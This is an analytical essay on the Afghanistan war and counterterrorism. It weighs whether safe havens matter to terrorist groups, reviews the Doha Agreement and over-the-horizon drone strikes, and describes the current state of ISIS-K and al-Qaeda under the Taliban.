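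Some people also think that governments should spend more to prevent terrorism than to prevent other deaths, because terrorism causes more fear. Mueller and Stewart reply that officials who spend heavily on measures that save few lives could save more by spending the money elsewhere. The Cato Institute's *Counter Terrorism Spending* makes a similar case. It estimates that all American counterterrorism spending since September 11 would need to have saved 188,740 lives to break even, while terrorists killed 172 people in the United States from 2002 to 2017. The comparison is incomplete, because the spending might be part of the reason so few people died.

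On this calculation, the campaign that broke up the camps would have been worth its $3.8 billion if it lowered the chance of one more September 11 by two percentage points, and it very probably did. The later spending is much harder to justify. Its defenders could say that leaving in 2002 would have let al-Qaeda back in, but that would justify the spending only if keeping al-Qaeda out required a war on this scale. The calculation does not cover whether the war was just, or what it was worth to Afghans who went to school or voted because of it.

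### Why killing the Taliban did not defeat them

Schroden (2026), an analyst at the research organisation CNA who studied the war for 13 years as it happened, examines a method that American forces used against both al-Qaeda and the Taliban in *What Have We Learned from the 9/11 Wars?* Special forces and intelligence units identified a target, raided or struck it, and used captured phones, papers and prisoners to find the next one. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the counterterrorism force in Iraq and Afghanistan, increased the pace from several operations a week to ten or more a night.

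Targeting leaders badly damaged al-Qaeda's core, but the Taliban kept growing while American forces killed thousands of their commanders. Schroden attributes this partly to differences between the groups. Al-Qaeda was small, hierarchical and mostly Arab, so it had few experienced leaders and could not easily replace them from the local population. The Taliban were 30 to 50 times larger, deliberately decentralised and entirely Afghan. When a commander was killed, there was usually a deputy to replace him, often one with relatives in the same district.

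Schroden also thinks the method rested on a false comparison. It derived from theories for destroying physical systems such as power grids, where engineers can predict what will fail when a part is removed. People respond to a loss by adapting, taking revenge or recruiting, and no equation reliably predicts which they will do. The method also focused only on the enemy. Published estimates of the share of operations that found their intended target range from 50 to 95 per cent. At ten operations a night, about 180 to 1,800 a year missed. In some the target had left, but others hit the homes of people with no connection to the insurgency. Schroden concludes that this harm made the killing counterproductive.

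He sees the same mistake in the American war against Iran in 2026. Iran's government was still in place and in control of the Strait of Hormuz after more than 10,000 strikes and the killing of its supreme leader on the first day.

Schroden makes a convincing case that killing Taliban fighters was not enough to win. It is harder to show that the killing made things worse, because the Taliban might have grown even faster without the raids. The Taliban also differed from al-Qaeda in more than structure. Al-Qaeda had lost its host before most of the targeted killing began, and the CIA pursued it inside Pakistan. The Taliban's leaders lived in Pakistan for most of the war with much less to fear. The Taliban's size and local roots may have mattered more than their haven, but they had both during the war, so the effects are hard to separate.

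### Was defeat avoidable?

The Afghanistan War Commission may eventually give the fullest official account of what the war cost. Its 2025 report lists twelve themes, which it describes as areas for study, not final judgements. Several concern the growth of the mission: whether its aims were compatible, whether agencies with separate plans worked against each other, and whether American aid made the Afghan army dependent on support it could never replace. The commission is also asking why Washington treated the Taliban and al-Qaeda as a single enemy for so long, and why it opened serious talks only after it had withdrawn most of its troops and lost much of its bargaining power.

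The Afghanistan War Commission's most basic question is whether a stable Afghan state was ever necessary. After the withdrawal, the Biden administration said it could protect Americans by watching and striking terrorists from outside the country. The commission asks why, if that was true, Washington and its partners put so much money and effort into building a government in Kabul. The commission had conducted 381 interviews by the end of July and is seeking an extension so that it can publish its final report in August 2027 (Afghanistan War Commission, 2026). The CIA has refused to show it some documents and offered briefings instead.

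The Atlantic Council's *The six strategic mistakes that led to US defeat in Afghanistan* (2026) contends that defeat was more the result of decisions that weakened America's ability to prevent the Taliban's resurgence than an inevitable outcome. Some of the former officials SIGAR interviewed agree. Lute said that leaving the Taliban out of the Bonn conference "set the fuse" for the fall of Kabul. James Mattis, a former defence secretary, favoured a slow withdrawal lasting a generation. Andrew Natsios, who ran the American aid agency from 2001 to 2006, thought a small force could have stayed indefinitely, as American troops have in Japan and South Korea.

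The comparison with Japan and South Korea is weak, because American troops there were not fighting an insurgency. By the later years of the war the Taliban held more territory than at any time since 2001, even though the Afghan army had received more than $80 billion. Carter Malkasian, a former adviser to America's top general, told SIGAR that there was very little evidence the Afghan forces would have succeeded if the United States had stayed, and that by 2012 very few people thought the insurgency could be defeated. A small force might still have delayed the Taliban's victory, but Afghan soldiers would have kept dying in large numbers.

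The argument that the defeat was avoidable is stronger for the first years of the war. The Taliban had offered to surrender, the insurgency had barely begun, and the United States had not yet committed itself to a government that needed foreign money to survive. Ronald Neumann, ambassador from 2005 to 2007, objects that the war looked won in 2002, so giving a beaten enemy a place in politics would have taken remarkable foresight. This is a fair defence of the officials' judgement, but it does not show that the later war was inevitable, since an amnesty would have required officials only to accept terms Karzai had already announced.

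## The dispute over whether terrorists need territory

Supporters of the long war in Afghanistan justified its cost mainly by arguing that al-Qaeda would use the country to attack the United States again if the Taliban won. The argument became central in 2009, when President Obama was deciding whether to send more troops. That August he told a veterans' group that an unchecked Taliban insurgency would give al-Qaeda a larger haven from which to plot against Americans. *The 'Safe Haven' Myth* (Mueller, 2009) reports that Richard Holbrooke, Obama's envoy to the region, called al-Qaeda's likely return "the only justification for what we're doing".

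### The sceptics of 2009

Paul Pillar, deputy chief of the CIA's counterterrorist center from 1997 to 1999, challenged this reasoning in a Washington Post column that the Bangor Daily News reprinted. He accepted that a group with a haven will use it, for example to give recruits basic training. But he argued that the operations most important to future attacks do not need a haven, and that even a very deadly attack takes few recruits. He wrote that the most important preparations for the September 11 attacks took place in German apartments, Spanish hotel rooms and American flight schools. He added that the internet had made terrorist groups less dependent on a headquarters, and that al-Qaeda by then mattered more for inspiring attacks than for directing them.

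Pillar's example is only half right, since al-Qaeda's leaders chose the hijackers in Afghanistan.

Stephen Walt, a professor of international affairs at Harvard, gave six reasons for doubt in a blog post that August. He wrote that only some South Asian jihadists wanted to attack the United States and that the Taliban might not shelter al-Qaeda again. He also argued that Afghanistan was a poor base for attacking America, that American aircraft could still bomb any camps that reopened, and that more troops would help the enemy recruit. Finally, he noted that the Afghan fighters who drove out the Soviet army in 1989 had not followed it home.

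Bergen (2009), in *How Realistic is Walt’s Realism?*, replied that the Taliban had lost power because they refused to give up bin Laden, so they would certainly take al-Qaeda back. He also pointed out that men trained in Afghanistan had bombed two American embassies in 1998 and the warship USS Cole in 2000. Reynolds (2009), in *False comfort on Afghanistan*, added that some jihadists had in fact followed the Soviets home. Shamil Basaev, a Chechen commander, said he had trained at Khost in 1994. He and Khattab, a Saudi who had also trained in Afghanistan, later set up camps in Chechnya, and in 1999 they invaded neighbouring Dagestan, setting off a second war with Russia. Reynolds considered the Afghan camps a contributing cause of these wars, but not the main one.

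According to Reynolds, Walt did not dispute Bergen's history but said his real complaint was that nobody had weighed the war's benefits against its costs. Whether the war was worth fighting is a different question from whether havens help terrorists, and the debate has often confused the two. Critics tend to show that terrorists can attack without a haven and conclude that the war was not worth fighting, while defenders tend to show that havens are useful and conclude that it was, but neither conclusion follows from the evidence.

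### Where the plotters were based

In January 2015 Micah Zenko and Amelia Mae Wolf of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research organisation, tried to settle the dispute by counting where the perpetrators of 63 jihadist plots and attacks against the American homeland were based. About half were based in the United States and about a fifth in Britain, according to *Why Terrorists Do Not Need Territory*, an essay that agrees with them. Zenko and Wolf concluded that a hotel room in Hoboken, New Jersey, could be as useful to a terrorist as a hut in the Afghan province of Helmand.

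Hochberg (2015), in *What's in a Safe Haven?*, objects that Hoboken is not a haven in Arsenault and Bacon's sense, because the American authorities are willing and able to arrest terrorists there. The record of plots inside the United States supports him. The Congressional Research Service's *American Jihadist Terrorism* (2014) counted 74 plots by Americans, or by residents and visitors radicalised largely in the United States, between September 2001 and January 2014. Only five of the plots led to attacks, and at least 40 involved informants or undercover officers.

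Poplin replies more broadly by dividing attacks into three types. A group's leaders plan and run directed attacks, which are usually the largest. In networked attacks, fighters return home from a war and form their own circles, which may act without orders. In inspired attacks, the attackers have no connection to the group. Poplin argues that havens matter most for directed attacks, but that they also produce the veterans behind networked attacks and much of the propaganda behind inspired ones. The point about propaganda is the weakest, since a group can make a video almost anywhere.

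Zenko and Wolf counted people by where they were based, but Poplin's argument is about where they trained and who directed them, so the count does not rebut it. The September 11 hijackers had been living in the United States for months when they attacked, so a count by residence could list them as based there.

The choice of plots is also a problem. Zenko and Wolf say in *Challenging the Terrorist Safe Haven Myth* that they took their list from the Congressional Research Service's report, which leaves out foreigners radicalised abroad. The report therefore excludes the 2001 attempt to blow up an airliner with a shoe bomb, the 2006 airliner plot and the 2009 Detroit bomb, which are among the cases most likely to involve a haven. Zenko and Wolf added details of the plotters' travel from a Heritage Foundation list, *60 Terrorist Plots Since 9/11* (Bucci, Carafano and Zuckerman 2013). The large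 British share suggests that they also added some of the missing plots, but they don't mention this in their account of the method.

Even a complete list would include only plots from after September 2001, when the United States was attacking al-Qaeda's havens. If few of them came from havens, that could mean either that havens matter little or that the attacks were working. The Congressional Research Service favours the second explanation, crediting counterterrorism with making it harder for foreign networks to strike far from their bases.

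Zenko and Wolf also counted 335 Americans killed by terrorism since September 11, most of them in Iraq and Afghanistan. Of the eight countries with the next most deaths, only three contained havens. But attacks often happen somewhere other than where they were planned. When al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania in 1998, killing 224 people, its leaders were in Afghanistan.

The count does show that most people who plot jihadist attacks in the United States already live there. START (2017), a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, later found that 81.7 per cent of the American perpetrators were residents. *Jihadist Terrorism 16 Years After 9/11* (2017), a New America assessment, found that no foreign group had trained the perpetrators of the eleven lethal jihadist attacks in the country since 2001. A partial exception came in December 2019, when a Saudi air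 force trainee killed three sailors at a naval base in Pensacola, Florida. The FBI found that he had been in contact with AQAP for years.

### Sageman, Hoffman and self-organised cells

A better count would record who trained, paid and directed the plotters. Marc Sageman, a psychiatrist and former CIA officer, made such a count for North America, Western Europe and Australia. He had argued in his 2008 book *Leaderless Jihad* that the main threat to the West now came from groups of friends who radicalised together and organised their own attacks, rather than from al-Qaeda's core.

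Bruce Hoffman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, attacked Sageman's new book in *Foreign Affairs*. He thought al-Qaeda was "alive, well, resurgent", as quoted in Columbia University Press' *Bruce Hoffman and the Feud over Terrorism* (2008), and was again running operations from Pakistan's tribal areas. Sageman replied in print that Hoffman had misrepresented him. His book described al-Qaeda's core as contained but not dead, and recommended capturing or eliminating its members. Hoffman answered that evidence of al-Qaeda's direction had kept emerging since the 2005 London bombings, and that Sageman had not published the data behind the new book.

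Sageman gave the Senate more detail in October 2009 in *Confronting al-Qaeda* (Sageman 2009), which covers 60 plots by 46 networks between 1993 and 2008. When in doubt, he attributed a plot to an organisation, but he left out lone attackers with no connection to other jihadists. The first row of the table below omits one unsolved bombing.

| Role | Al-Qaeda core | Affiliated group | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
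| Directed the plot (59 plots) | 12 (20%) | 15 (25%) | 32 (54%) |
| Trained at least one member (46 networks) | 16 (35%) | 10 (22%) | 20 (43%) |

Sageman emphasised the most recent five years, when 25 of 33 plots had no direction from any formal group. This supports his view that self-organised cells had become the most common threat. But more than half of the networks in the full survey had a member who had trained abroad. Sageman warned that training is not control, and that some of it taught no useful bomb-making. Even so, a cell that chooses its own target can still depend on skills that someone learned in a haven.

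The dates of the plots directed by al-Qaeda's core also suggest that sanctuary helps. Sageman lists six from 1999 to 2001, none in 2002 or 2003, and six from 2004 to 2007. The gap began after al-Qaeda lost Afghanistan and ended once it had settled in Pakistan's tribal areas. Sageman himself told the senators that since losing its Afghan sanctuary, al-Qaeda "has had trouble projecting to the West". Twelve plots are too few to prove the point, and arrests and tighter border controls may explain part of the gap.

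Sageman and Hoffman were partly arguing about different things. Sageman was right about who carried out most plots, but al-Qaeda's core was still behind some of the most dangerous ones, as Hoffman argued.

### Attacks and plots after 2001

In *Terrorist ‘safe havens’ are a myth*, a 2019 newspaper article, Glaser and Mueller claim that the attackers in Madrid in 2004, London in 2005 and Paris in 2015 did not operate from a haven or have their plans coordinated from one. The evidence for this claim is strongest for Madrid.

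The Madrid bombers killed 191 people on commuter trains in March 2004. Most were North African immigrants in Spain, and they used explosives stolen from a Spanish mine. Sageman does not list the bombing among the attacks directed by al-Qaeda's core or an affiliated group. The Spanish scholar Fernando Reinares later argued that Amer Azizi, a former member of the Madrid network who had joined al-Qaeda in Pakistan, connected the bombers to its leaders. Even if he is right, the bombers did most of their preparation in Spain.

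The London attack of 7 July 2005 is harder to classify. Four British men killed 52 people on the city's transport system, and two of them had spent the previous winter in Pakistan. Bergen says that al-Qaeda coordinated the attack from the tribal areas. Sageman counted it as an al-Qaeda operation because of the bombers' alleged training, but found no sign of al-Qaeda money or of extensive contact after they came home. The British inquest, which ended in 2011, heard evidence favouring Bergen's account, which showed that the leading bomber had received calls from public telephones in Pakistan in the weeks before the attack.

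There is much less doubt about the airliner plot that British police broke up in August 2006. The plotters meant to destroy seven aircraft flying from Heathrow to the United States and Canada, using liquid explosives disguised as drinks. Sageman, who usually plays down al-Qaeda's control, reports that the plotters communicated almost daily with its core in Pakistan. Bergen estimates that the attack could have killed up to 1,500 people.

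The 2009 attempt to bomb a Detroit-bound airliner required a skilled bomb-maker and somewhere to work, but not camps for thousands of men. Umar Farouk Abdulmutallab, a young Nigerian, joined AQAP in Yemen that year. According to American prosecutors, the group trained him, gave him a bomb hidden in his underwear and told him to detonate it over the United States. He tried on Christmas Day, but the bomb burned without exploding.

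In January 2015 two brothers killed 12 people at and around the Paris offices of the satirical magazine Charlie Hebdo. Poplin cites reports that the brothers had trained with AQAP in Yemen and treats the attack as networked, with no clear evidence that AQAP directed the details. In November the Islamic State killed 130 people in and around Paris. Most of the attackers had fought in Syria, where the group held territory and organised the operation, but the cell rented flats and made its bombs in Belgium.

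These cases show how a group can divide its work between a haven and an ordinary city. People in the haven can train the attackers, test explosives and give advice, while the attackers find housing, buy materials and study the target in the city where they live. The death tolls are less conclusive. September 11 and the London bombings account for more than nine-tenths of the deaths in the plots Sageman surveyed, though al-Qaeda's core directed only a fifth of the plots. Excluding September 11, the core's plots together killed fewer people than the Madrid bombings. The airliner plot would have reversed that result if it had succeeded.

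### Cross-national studies

Case studies can mislead because researchers tend to choose famous attacks. Cross-national studies compare many countries or groups, but most measure havens only indirectly.

The political scientist James Piazza compared 197 countries from 1973 to 2003 and found that those with chronic state failure were more likely to host groups that attacked across borders, to have citizens who carried out such attacks, and to suffer them. Bridget Coggins separated different kinds of failure in her study of the years 1999 to 2008. She found that political collapse and war were associated with more terrorism, but poverty and poor public services generally were not. *Why Terrorists Do Not Need Territory* cites Niger and Burkina Faso, two poor countries in her study that produced almost no terrorism. Both have since become centres of jihadist insurgency, so little terrorism in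 one decade does not show that a country is safe.

State failure is a poor proxy for safe haven in these comparisons, because the weakest states often make bad refuges. In Somalia in the 1990s, al-Qaeda had to pay off bandits and lacked clean water and good communications. Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations argues that a weak state with a corrupt government is more useful to terrorists than a collapsed one, according to ASIS International (2011).

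In a 2012 article, David Carter examined how state support affected the survival of terrorist groups. He found that money, weapons and other resources helped groups hold together, but groups that received safe haven from a state were more likely to be destroyed by the government they were fighting. Carter suggests that a host state may betray a group it shelters to avoid an attack on its own territory. The Taliban refused to betray al-Qaeda, but sheltering in a known country still exposed the group to invasion.

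Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer compared the number of people killed by 395 terrorist organisations between 1998 and 2005. Groups that controlled territory killed more people, as did larger groups, groups with more allies and groups with certain religious ideologies. State sponsorship made no clear difference. Their study is the most direct support for the claim that territory makes terrorists deadlier, but most of the killing took place in the groups' own regions, so it provides little evidence about attacks on distant countries.

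### The selection problem

The strength that helps a group capture territory may also make it deadlier. A group with 5,000 disciplined fighters is more likely than a group with 50 to capture a district and to kill many people, so groups with territory would look deadlier even if the territory gave them no advantage. Asal and Rethemeyer adjusted for size, but only in rough bands, and a group's discipline and its leaders' skill are hard to measure.

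Selection bias can also distort Carter's result. Governments are more likely to send their armies after dangerous groups than harmless ones, and hosts may also prefer to shelter dangerous groups. Having a haven would then be associated with a group's destruction even if it didn't cause it.

The best way around the problem is to follow one group when it gains or loses a haven for reasons unrelated to its strength. The closest cases are al-Qaeda's expulsion from Sudan and the 2001 invasion of Afghanistan, each of which was followed by a lull of about two years in its attacks. Al-Qaeda also lost many members both times, so the loss of a haven may not fully explain the lulls, but both cases suggest that it reduced the group's ability to attack for a while.

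Losing territory can also lead a group to attack more abroad. As the Islamic State retreated in Iraq and Syria, the Combating Terrorism Center warned of a surge in such attacks. The group still had trained fighters and now had more reason to use them elsewhere.

### Necessity, scale and price

Terrorists can attack without a haven, as local residents have done dozens of times. *The Origins of America's Jihadists* (Jenkins 2017) counts 22 jihadist attacks in the United States since September 11 and attributes most jihadist activity there to homegrown terrorists. Few specialists defend the claim that every attack requires a haven, and Poplin calls it a straw man.

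There is much better evidence that a haven lets a group attempt larger attacks. The strongest evidence comes from plots that needed experts, repeated instructions or years of preparation, such as September 11 and the 2006 airliner plot. But the Madrid bombings show that a local cell can sometimes kill as many people as a directed one. A haven also adds little danger to the West if the group using it has other enemies. Hochberg points out that most of the groups sheltering in Pakistan posed almost no threat to the American homeland.

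Whether occupation is justified is a separate question. Pillar's column offers the sensible test that preventing the haven must reduce the terrorist threat by enough to justify the lives and money spent, after allowing for any terrorism the occupation provokes. This test is very demanding, given the earlier estimate that the war would have had to prevent eleven or twelve attacks on the scale of September 11.

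While Western troops were in Afghanistan, the London bombers trained in Pakistan, the airliner plotters took instructions from there, and the Detroit bomb plot came from Yemen. The occupation closed one haven but left these others open. It may have stopped al-Qaeda from rebuilding in a better haven than Pakistan or Yemen, but the occupation has to be compared with cheaper ways of achieving that.

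Davis (2020) argues in *Debunking the safe haven myth* that American intelligence and air power can deny terrorists a haven without an occupation. He cites nine points between 1998 and 2000 at which different decisions might have led to bin Laden's death. This is weak evidence for his argument, because bin Laden survived all of them. Armed drones later improved the odds but still needed local informants and nearby bases.

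Provocation is harder to measure. Sageman blames the invasion of Iraq for the rise in self-organised plots, which peaked a year later, but the timing alone does not prove that the invasion caused the rise. Bergen cited a poll in which 63 per cent of Afghans still approved of the foreign troops in 2009. That level of approval makes a general revolt seem less likely, but the poll does not measure the anger of the minority who might join the Taliban or of Muslims in the West.

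American policy has since moved away from treating every haven as equally dangerous. The May 2026 counterterrorism strategy prioritizes terrorists who can attack abroad, according to a Fox News opinion article.

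## The Taliban's return and American counterterrorism from a distance

Davis argued in 2020 that the United States could keep terrorists from using Afghanistan without occupying it. That argument has been tested since August 2021, when the Taliban retook the country and the last American troops left. The United States now relies on intelligence and aircraft based elsewhere, and on a promise the Taliban made in exchange for the withdrawal.

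### The Doha Agreement

American and Taliban negotiators signed the Doha Agreement in Qatar on 29 February 2020. The Afghan government was not a party to it. The United States undertook to withdraw all foreign forces within 14 months. The Taliban undertook not to let anyone, including al-Qaeda, use Afghan soil to threaten the security of the United States and its allies. They accepted several duties towards any group or person who posed such a threat:

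- They would tell their own members not to cooperate with them.
- They would stop them from recruiting, training and raising money, and would not host them.
- They would not give them visas, passports or other papers for entering Afghanistan.

The agreement did not require the Taliban to renounce al-Qaeda or expel its members, and the Taliban could argue that a member who stayed quiet threatened nobody. Bush had demanded much more in his ultimatum of September 2001, including inspections of the camps.

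The published text provided for no inspectors and no procedure for deciding whether either side had broken its commitments. Two annexes remained secret. American agencies watch from outside the country, and the UN Monitoring Team collects information from governments but has no power to search a suspected camp. The Security Council renewed the team's mandate for 12 months in 2026, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Authorizes 12-Month Extension of Monitoring Team Supporting Taliban Sanctions Committee* (2026). A UN cash shortage severely limited the team's travel in 2025, although some members reached Kabul, according to the UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025).

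The Taliban told the UN team that they comply fully with the agreement and that al-Qaeda has no presence in Afghanistan. The State Department says the Taliban have broken their counterterrorism commitments, according to the Lead Inspector General's *Operation Enduring Sentinel and Other U.S. Government Activities Related to Afghanistan* (2026), a regular audit for Congress. American officials held no direct talks with the Taliban about those commitments between April and June 2026, though the two sides did discuss detained Americans.

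The agreement's rule on travel papers should be among the easiest to check. The Monitoring Team's August 2026 report found that al-Qaeda leaders in Afghanistan had received Afghan identity cards, according to Chu Hai College. But this is not clearly a breach, because the agreement mentions only papers for entering the country, and these leaders already lived there.

When it left, the United States also gave up its main means of enforcement, the threat to stay. It can still withhold recognition, which only Russia had granted by late 2025, and keep its sanctions in place. The Taliban also cannot access about $4.1 billion from Afghanistan's central bank reserves that is held in a fund in Switzerland.

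### The collapse of August 2021

By January 2021 the United States had cut its force to 2,500 troops. In April President Biden announced that the rest would leave by September, and the contractors who maintained the Afghan air force began leaving too. Many Afghan units surrendered without a fight. The Taliban took their first provincial capital on 6 August and entered Kabul on 15 August, after President Ghani had fled.

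American troops held Kabul airport for another two weeks and helped fly out more than 120,000 people. On 26 August an ISIS-K suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at Abbey Gate, one of the airport's entrances. The last American troops left on 30 August.

Al-Qaeda was already present in at least 15 of Afghanistan's 34 provinces in July 2021, according to a UN report cited in Dawn's *Al Qaeda present in 15 Afghan provinces* (2021). Its presence today is therefore not entirely due to the withdrawal.

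### How over-the-horizon counterterrorism works

Over-the-horizon counterterrorism means watching and striking groups in a country from bases outside it. The American mission in Afghanistan, Operation Enduring Sentinel, began in October 2021 and runs mainly from Qatar. Analysts must first learn that a dangerous person is in the country, through intercepted messages, satellite images, friendly governments or remaining informants. They must then confirm his identity and learn his routine. If officials approve a strike, an armed drone flies in, and analysts judge the result from aerial surveillance and intercepted phone calls.

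Afghanistan has no coast, and American aircraft cannot cross Iran, so flights from Qatar go around Iran and over Pakistan. The route to Kabul is roughly 2,300 kilometres, or about seven hours at the cruising speed of a Reaper drone. Every hour of travel costs two hours of watching, because the drone also has to return:

time over target = endurance − 2 × flight time

A drone that can fly for 20 hours can spend 18 of them over a target one hour from its base, but only 6 over a target seven hours away. Watching one house around the clock from the farther base takes four flights a day, three times as many as from the nearer one. The flights also depend on Pakistan's permission to use its airspace.

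People on the ground are harder to replace. William Burns, then director of the CIA, told senators in April 2021 that the government's ability to collect intelligence and act on it would diminish. That December General Frank McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, estimated that the United States had kept 1 or 2 per cent of its former ability to see into Afghanistan. Without raids, American forces also no longer capture phones and papers that could lead them to the next target, so they have to begin each search almost from scratch.

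This network has kept shrinking. In May 2026 the State Department announced that it would close its consulate in Peshawar, the American diplomatic post nearest the Afghan border. Other conflicts can also disrupt the network. During the war with Iran, the United States ordered 14 of the 15 staff in its Afghan affairs office in Qatar to leave.

Operating from a distance has made the mission much cheaper, although its exact cost is unknown. The Pentagon requested $218 million for it in fiscal year 2026, about 0.2 per cent of the war's average annual cost. The armed services reported nearly $5.4 billion in obligations for the same year, but Lead Inspector General staff learned that this included spending unrelated to Afghanistan. Even the higher figure is less than 5 per cent of the war's annual average. Neither figure shows what the CIA spends.

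### Two strikes in Kabul

American drones carried out the two best-known strikes of this period in the same city, eleven months apart.

| | 29 August 2021 | 31 July 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Intended target | A suspected ISIS-K car bomber | Ayman al-Zawahiri, al-Qaeda's leader |
| Basis for identifying him | His car, route and cargo | His family's move to the house, then months of watching him there |
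| Observation before the strike | About eight hours | Several months |
| Time pressure | Officials expected an attack that day | No known plot forced a decision |
| Killed | Ten civilians, seven of them children | Zawahiri; no civilians, according to American officials |

Three days after the Abbey Gate bombing, the troops at the airport expected another attack. They had reports that ISIS-K would use a white Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Kabul. A drone crew began following one after it stopped near a building that analysts linked to the group. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American food charity. He spent the day on errands, and the crew mistook the water containers he loaded into his car for explosives. A missile hit the car as he pulled into his family's courtyard.

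General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, at first called the strike "righteous". The Pentagon admitted its mistake on 17 September, after journalists had traced Ahmadi's movements and spoken to his relatives and colleagues. An Air Force inquiry found no violation of the law and blamed errors, poor communication and confirmation bias. The video showed a child at the scene two minutes before the launch, but the people watching had missed it.

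The United States still had thousands of troops a few kilometres away and a drone overhead all day, so distance does not explain this failure. The Americans lacked someone who knew the driver and enough time to find such a person. A mission run from Qatar has fewer informants, and a warning of an imminent attack would leave it just as little time.

The search for Zawahiri was much slower. In early 2022 American agencies learned that his wife, daughter and grandchildren had moved to a house in central Kabul. They later identified him there through several sources of intelligence. He never seemed to leave, but he often stood on a balcony. Analysts studied how to kill him without collapsing the building on his family. Biden approved the strike on 25 July, and six days later two missiles killed Zawahiri on the balcony.

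This success shows that the method can work against a man who stays in one place for months, if the United States is willing to wait. Bin Laden was vulnerable for the same reason. The strike is weak evidence that drones could stop a bomb-maker who moves every few days or a small class of recruits meeting indoors. The United States announced no other strike in Afghanistan between its withdrawal and the end of 2025.

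A lieutenant of Sirajuddin Haqqani, the Taliban's interior minister and head of the Haqqani network, ran the Kabul safe house where Zawahiri was living, according to Long War Journal's *Al Qaeda expands its network of training camps in Afghanistan*. The United States called sheltering him a gross violation of the Doha Agreement. The Taliban said they had not known he was in Kabul and accused the United States of violating the agreement by bombing the city.

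Some Taliban leaders may have been unaware of Zawahiri's presence. The UN team reports that the Haqqanis can do largely as they wish if they do not endanger the movement's unity. But a government can hardly plead ignorance when its own interior minister's circle was housing him. The Taliban, or at least the Haqqanis, chose to shelter Zawahiri, but the events around the 2021 strike showed that the Taliban lacked the capacity to stop ISIS-K. Their fighters manned checkpoints around the airport, yet the Abbey Gate bomber still got through.

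### The predictions of 2021

American officials expected the terrorist threat to return quickly. In September 2021 the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, said that al-Qaeda might need one to two years to build some ability to threaten the United States. Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, gave senators a similar estimate for al-Qaeda in October and thought ISIS-K could be ready to attack abroad in six to twelve months. Daniel Byman, a terrorism scholar at Georgetown University, was among those who doubted that a Taliban victory would bring back the threat of 2001.

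More than five years after the withdrawal, no known al-Qaeda attack in Europe or North America has come from Afghanistan. According to the Lead Inspector General's report for the second half of 2025, the DIA found "no indication" that the group was rebuilding an attack capability there. In February 2026 the UN Monitoring Team described most jihadist plots in Europe and North America as simple and either self-initiated or only loosely connected to groups overseas.

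The officials had forecast al-Qaeda's capabilities rather than its choices, so the absence of attacks does not by itself prove them wrong. The DIA's later finding is more direct evidence against the forecast, because it concerns capability and comes from the agency that made the prediction. But the DIA based that finding on the reduced intelligence available from a distance.

The record is also hard to attribute to over-the-horizon strikes. One strike in more than four years cannot have physically suppressed an organisation, though fear of another may keep its leaders in hiding. The Taliban's restrictions, al-Qaeda's weakness and Western police work could each explain the calm at least as well.

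### ISIS-K and the attacks of 2024

Kahl's warning about ISIS-K proved more accurate, although the group took longer than he expected and its deadliest attacks abroad were outside the West. On 3 January 2024 two suicide bombers killed more than 90 people in Kerman, Iran, at a memorial for Qassem Soleimani, an Iranian general. On 22 March gunmen killed more than 140 people at Crocus City Hall, a concert venue near Moscow.

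ISIS-K had based its network for attacks abroad in Nimroz, a south-western province bordering Iran. According to the UN Security Council report of December 2025, people there reportedly planned both attacks and arranged the money and logistics for them. The network's members later tried to leave Afghanistan. Several countries broke up the network by sharing intelligence, but the Taliban refused to take part, even though they were at war with ISIS-K. The Taliban say they need outside help against the group, including intelligence and air support.

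The network's recruits came from a much wider area. Two ISIS-K operatives reportedly recruited about 600 Central Asians, mostly from Tajikistan and Uzbekistan. Many joined through online religious chat groups, where ISIS-K screened them. Some travelled to Afghanistan, some stayed at home and others went to Europe. None had a known background in terrorism. ISIS-K thus planned and funded attacks from Afghanistan without bringing every recruit there.

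In Arsenault and Bacon's terms, Nimroz was closer to a contested haven than to the kind of haven al-Qaeda had in Kandahar in 1999. The group held no territory openly and needed only a few planners in hiding. A host's hostility therefore reduces what a group can do but does not necessarily prevent a large attack abroad.

The Taliban's own campaign has still weakened ISIS-K considerably. They claim to have killed or captured hundreds of its members, including much of the senior leadership, and UN experts agree that the group has lost important commanders and carries out fewer attacks in Afghanistan. Pakistan helped by arresting ISIS-K's spokesman, Sultan Aziz Azam, in May 2025. The group's main English-language magazine stopped appearing in June and didn't return for several months. ISIS-K also reportedly lost about $100,000 in cryptocurrency because the authorities had arrested the people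 who could open the digital wallets.

ISIS-K nevertheless has about 2,000 fighters. Many are Central Asians, though most of its leaders are Afghan Pashtuns. In December 2024 one of its bombers killed Khalil Haqqani, the Taliban's minister for refugees and Sirajuddin's uncle. The group has also infiltrated the government, and UN experts consider the infiltration extensive. In April 2026 the Taliban arrested six members of their own security forces suspected of links to the group.

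Some of the violence has moved into Pakistan. The DIA reported that ISIS-K was running training camps there by February 2026. That month, one of the group's suicide bombers killed 32 people at a Shia mosque in Islamabad. Taliban pressure has weakened ISIS-K in Afghanistan, but the group may be evading it by dividing its members between the two countries, whose governments are fighting each other.

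### Al-Qaeda's position under the Taliban

The December 2025 UN report says that the Taliban host and support al-Qaeda while keeping tight control over it, and that al-Qaeda's senior commanders reportedly live in Kabul. *UN Report Finds Al-Qaeda and Other Militant Groups Afghanistan* (Rahmati, 2026) says the latest UN assessment still places the group's leaders there. Hamza al-Ghamdi is its most senior member in Afghanistan, according to Afghan Paper.

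Estimates of al-Qaeda's size depend on whom they include. The DIA counts fewer than a dozen core members in Afghanistan, while one UN member state counted up to 100 members of any rank. Neither figure appears to include al-Qaeda in the Indian Subcontinent (AQIS), the group's South Asian affiliate, which has 200 to 300 members, mostly in south-eastern areas where the Haqqani network is strong.

Al-Qaeda now matters less as a fighting force than as a source of training, advice and logistical help for other militants, above all the TTP. It also has a new camp in Nuristan, in the north-east, according to Chu Hai College's summary of the August 2026 UN report. Uighur militants from the Turkistan Islamic Party, who want an Islamic state in China's Xinjiang region, have trained there. One member state also reported that al-Qaeda trainers were working with separatists from Pakistan's Balochistan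 province.

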